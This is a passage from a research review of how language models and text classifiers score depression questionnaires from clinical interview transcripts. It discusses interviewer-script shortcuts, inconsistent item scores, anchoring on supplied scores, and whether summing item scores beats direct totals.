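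The table shows results for 35 evaluation interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. F1 is the average for the depressed and non-depressed groups. The error counts are the only ones that fit the published figures.

| Program | F1, participants' words | Errors | F1, Ellie's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 9 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Word network | 0.85 | 5 | 0.88 | 4 |

The network's advantage with Ellie's words is a difference of only one person. Still, it is remarkable that her side of the conversation was enough, since she chooses from only 191 set phrases.

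The shortcut works through Ellie's follow-up questions. She asks people whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If someone says yes, she may ask how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. A program given only her questions can therefore infer from "why did you stop" that the person has a history of treatment. The question about diagnosis is less useful to the program because its wording is the same whatever the answer.

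In one interview, the network relied on only four of Ellie's questions and ignored the one about diagnosis. The participant was first diagnosed at about age ten and hadn't been to therapy since their teens. A history like this may make current depression more likely, but it isn't a PHQ-8 symptom. The position of the questions also supports this explanation. Longformer did just as well with only the second half of Ellie's words, which contains most of the questions about mental health history, but its F1 fell to 0.60 with only the first half.

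Burdisso and colleagues then deliberately used the shortcut. They counted someone as depressed only if both versions of the network did, which raised F1 to 0.90, with three errors. At the time, this was the highest published result on these interviews from text alone. They presented it as a warning that a high score may reflect the interviewer's script.

Human interviewers can create the same problem. Watawana and colleagues repeated the test on Italian interviews with 116 people, where the interviewers had been told to say as little as possible. Longformer's average F1 was 0.98 with the interviewers' words and 0.79 with the participants'. A related network concentrated on questions about family, work and the past week.

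Including Ellie's words did little to improve Lin's prompted models, but a prompted model could still learn the pattern from scored example interviews or from a second stage trained on the same collection.

### Item answers that conflict

A model's item answers are inconsistent if a score contradicts its explanation, if the item scores don't add up to the stated total, or if the answers change when someone repeats the same request. Few studies count these errors directly.

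Reviewers in Kaliosis and colleagues' study judged that 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's claims about symptoms drew a wrong conclusion from the transcript. This is the closest figure to a rate of contradictory scores, although the reviewers were judging claims rather than scores. They barely agreed on whether the model had misjudged severity, so over-reading may be hard to measure even with human reviewers.

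Psycho Analyst's two requests used the same transcript but produced different totals, each matching the sum of its items. In Lin's study, replacing an item sum with a direct total changed a median of 24% of screening decisions. Having a program add up the items prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting totals is better.

Changes between identical runs depend on how researchers obtain the answers. Lin read the scores from the models' probabilities, and repeating the same requests for direct totals changed only 1 of 500 decisions. Most people let the model choose an answer at random according to its probabilities. The chance that two such runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the earlier invented example, the four possible answers for sleep had probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35:

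0.05² + 0.15² + 0.45² + 0.35² = 0.35

Two runs would therefore give different sleep scores 65% of the time. Real models often give one score a higher probability than in this example, and users can lower the randomness setting.

For most models, the average error of the item sums hardly changed across Kebe and colleagues' three runs. Qwen 3 14B's item sums had an MAE of 4.12 (SD 0.04), compared with 10.84 (SD 3.01) for its direct totals. Some of that difference may come from failed answers. A stable average doesn't show that individual answers were stable. If a model is 2 points too high for one patient in the first run and for a different patient in the second, its average error is the same both times.

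Models can also move their scores towards a number in the prompt. In the last stage of Tang's test, Psycho Analyst was given each participant's own PHQ-8 total, presented as another evaluator's score, and had to agree or disagree with it. In the printed example, it rejected the participant's total of 5 and kept its own score of 10. But across the 47 test interviews, the average error of the version without reference material fell from 3.53 points to 1.57. Tang calls this stage an independent assessment, but the model had just been given the correct answer, so the lower error shows how far it moved towards that answer and is weak evidence of how well it reads transcripts. If a clinician includes an earlier score in the prompt, the model may move its own score towards it.

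Models also disagree more about some symptoms than about others. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) compared how several models scored a 21-symptom depression questionnaire from simulated interviews. The models' scores differed most for changes in appetite, followed by agitation. Appetite was also hard to score in the DAIC interviews, where it seldom came up.

### Answers that agree too well

Perfectly consistent answers can be just as misleading, since a model may spread one overall impression across every item. Internal consistency did not predict accuracy across all of Lin's configurations. Among configurations of the same model, however, the more consistent ones tended to rank people better, with a median correlation of 0.51 in the first set of interviews and 0.34 in the second. The measure failed mainly when Lin compared different models, which is the comparison a clinic would most need it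 for when choosing one.

Agreement between models has a similar weakness. When configurations with good AUCs each flagged the same number of people as the questionnaire, two of them disagreed with each other on 18% of participants and with the questionnaire on 24%. Both differed from people's own answers in some of the same cases, which could be shared mistakes or cases in which the interview revealed more than the questionnaire. *EviDial* treats neither a single model's judgement nor simple agreement among several models as the truth.

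### Do item sums work better than direct totals?

Adding up separate scores should help if their errors are unrelated and partly cancel, but not if one wrong impression affects every item. For k items with errors of equal size, where r is the average correlation between the errors:

typical error of the total = typical item error × √(k × (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With eight items and a typical item error of 0.8 points, the total is off by about 2.3 points if the errors are unrelated, 4.8 if they correlate at 0.5, and 6.4 if they are identical.

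On the MADRS, Kebe and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B's average error was 0.74 points per item and 3.80 points for the sum of the ten items. These figures give a rough estimate of about 0.18 for the correlation between errors on different items, so the errors were largely unrelated. The estimate assumes that item errors and total errors have similarly shaped distributions, and any constant offset in the scores would make the correlation look higher than it is.

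Five studies allow some comparison between the two methods:

| Study | Source of the transcripts | Scores added up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kebe and colleagues | interviews covering all ten MADRS symptoms | 10 items | sums had lower errors with all 25 models |
| Rosenman and colleagues | DAIC interviews | 8 or 17 items, answered as the participant | sums had lower squared errors (24 against 33 for depression, 196 against 336 for PTSD) |
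| Tang | DAIC-WOZ interviews | 8 items, with explanations | GPT-4's error fell from 4.42 to 3.53 without reference material, but went from 3.28 to 3.32 with the PHQ-8 |
| Lin | DAIC-WOZ interviews | 8 items | equal median AUC, with higher scores from sums in 8 of 11 models |
| Kaliosis and colleagues | short recordings about people's lives | 4 symptom groups | direct totals mostly had higher correlations and lower errors |

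Symptom coverage is an obvious explanation for the difference between the first and last rows. A MADRS interview can provide separate evidence for each item, and in Fodor and colleagues' study GPT-4.1 reliably located this evidence for all ten symptoms. The short recordings often lack evidence for individual items.

But coverage can't explain everything, because the three middle studies used interviews from the same collection and still got different results. One reason may be how much information the models had about the questionnaire. When Rosenman and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a total, the prompt named the scale but didn't list its symptoms, while the item questions listed them all. Tang's figures fit this explanation. Breaking the score down by symptom helped GPT-4 when it had no reference material and when it had only the DSM-5 (3.98 to 3.00), but not when it had the PHQ-8. The comparison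 isn't clean, because the breakdown was also a second attempt at the same transcript, and the first total may already have been a sum of items.

The results also depend on the choice of statistic. Kebe and colleagues and Rosenman and colleagues measured errors in points, while Lin's AUCs measured only ranking and showed no difference. In Kebe and colleagues' study, summing item scores reduced errors far more than it improved screening. Item-by-item scoring may therefore mainly change how high the scores are. Higher scores are closer to people's own answers if the model otherwise scores too low, but further from them if it already scores too high.

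Kaliosis and colleagues' results partly support this. Without added background information, Llama 3.1 70B's average error was 13.91 points when it gave four ratings and 11.02 when it gave the total directly. After predictive redistribution, the errors were 8.50 and 8.37, so nearly all of the gap came from the level and spread of the scores. The direct totals still had a slightly higher correlation (0.450 against 0.417). The study is also a poor test of summing item scores, because it used four broad ratings instead of separate scores for the 17 checklist items.

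The evidence favours adding up item scores over estimating the total directly when the interview covers every symptom and the size of the score matters. Neither method has a clear advantage for ranking people from an ordinary conversation. A better test would give one model the full questionnaire with both methods and compare the two totals separately for transcripts that cover most symptoms and those that cover few.

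As Vail and colleagues argue, item scores are easier to check even when the totals are equally accurate. In Tang's study, only the breakdown by symptom showed that a participant had reached the cut-off because of one remark about not being able to help oneself.
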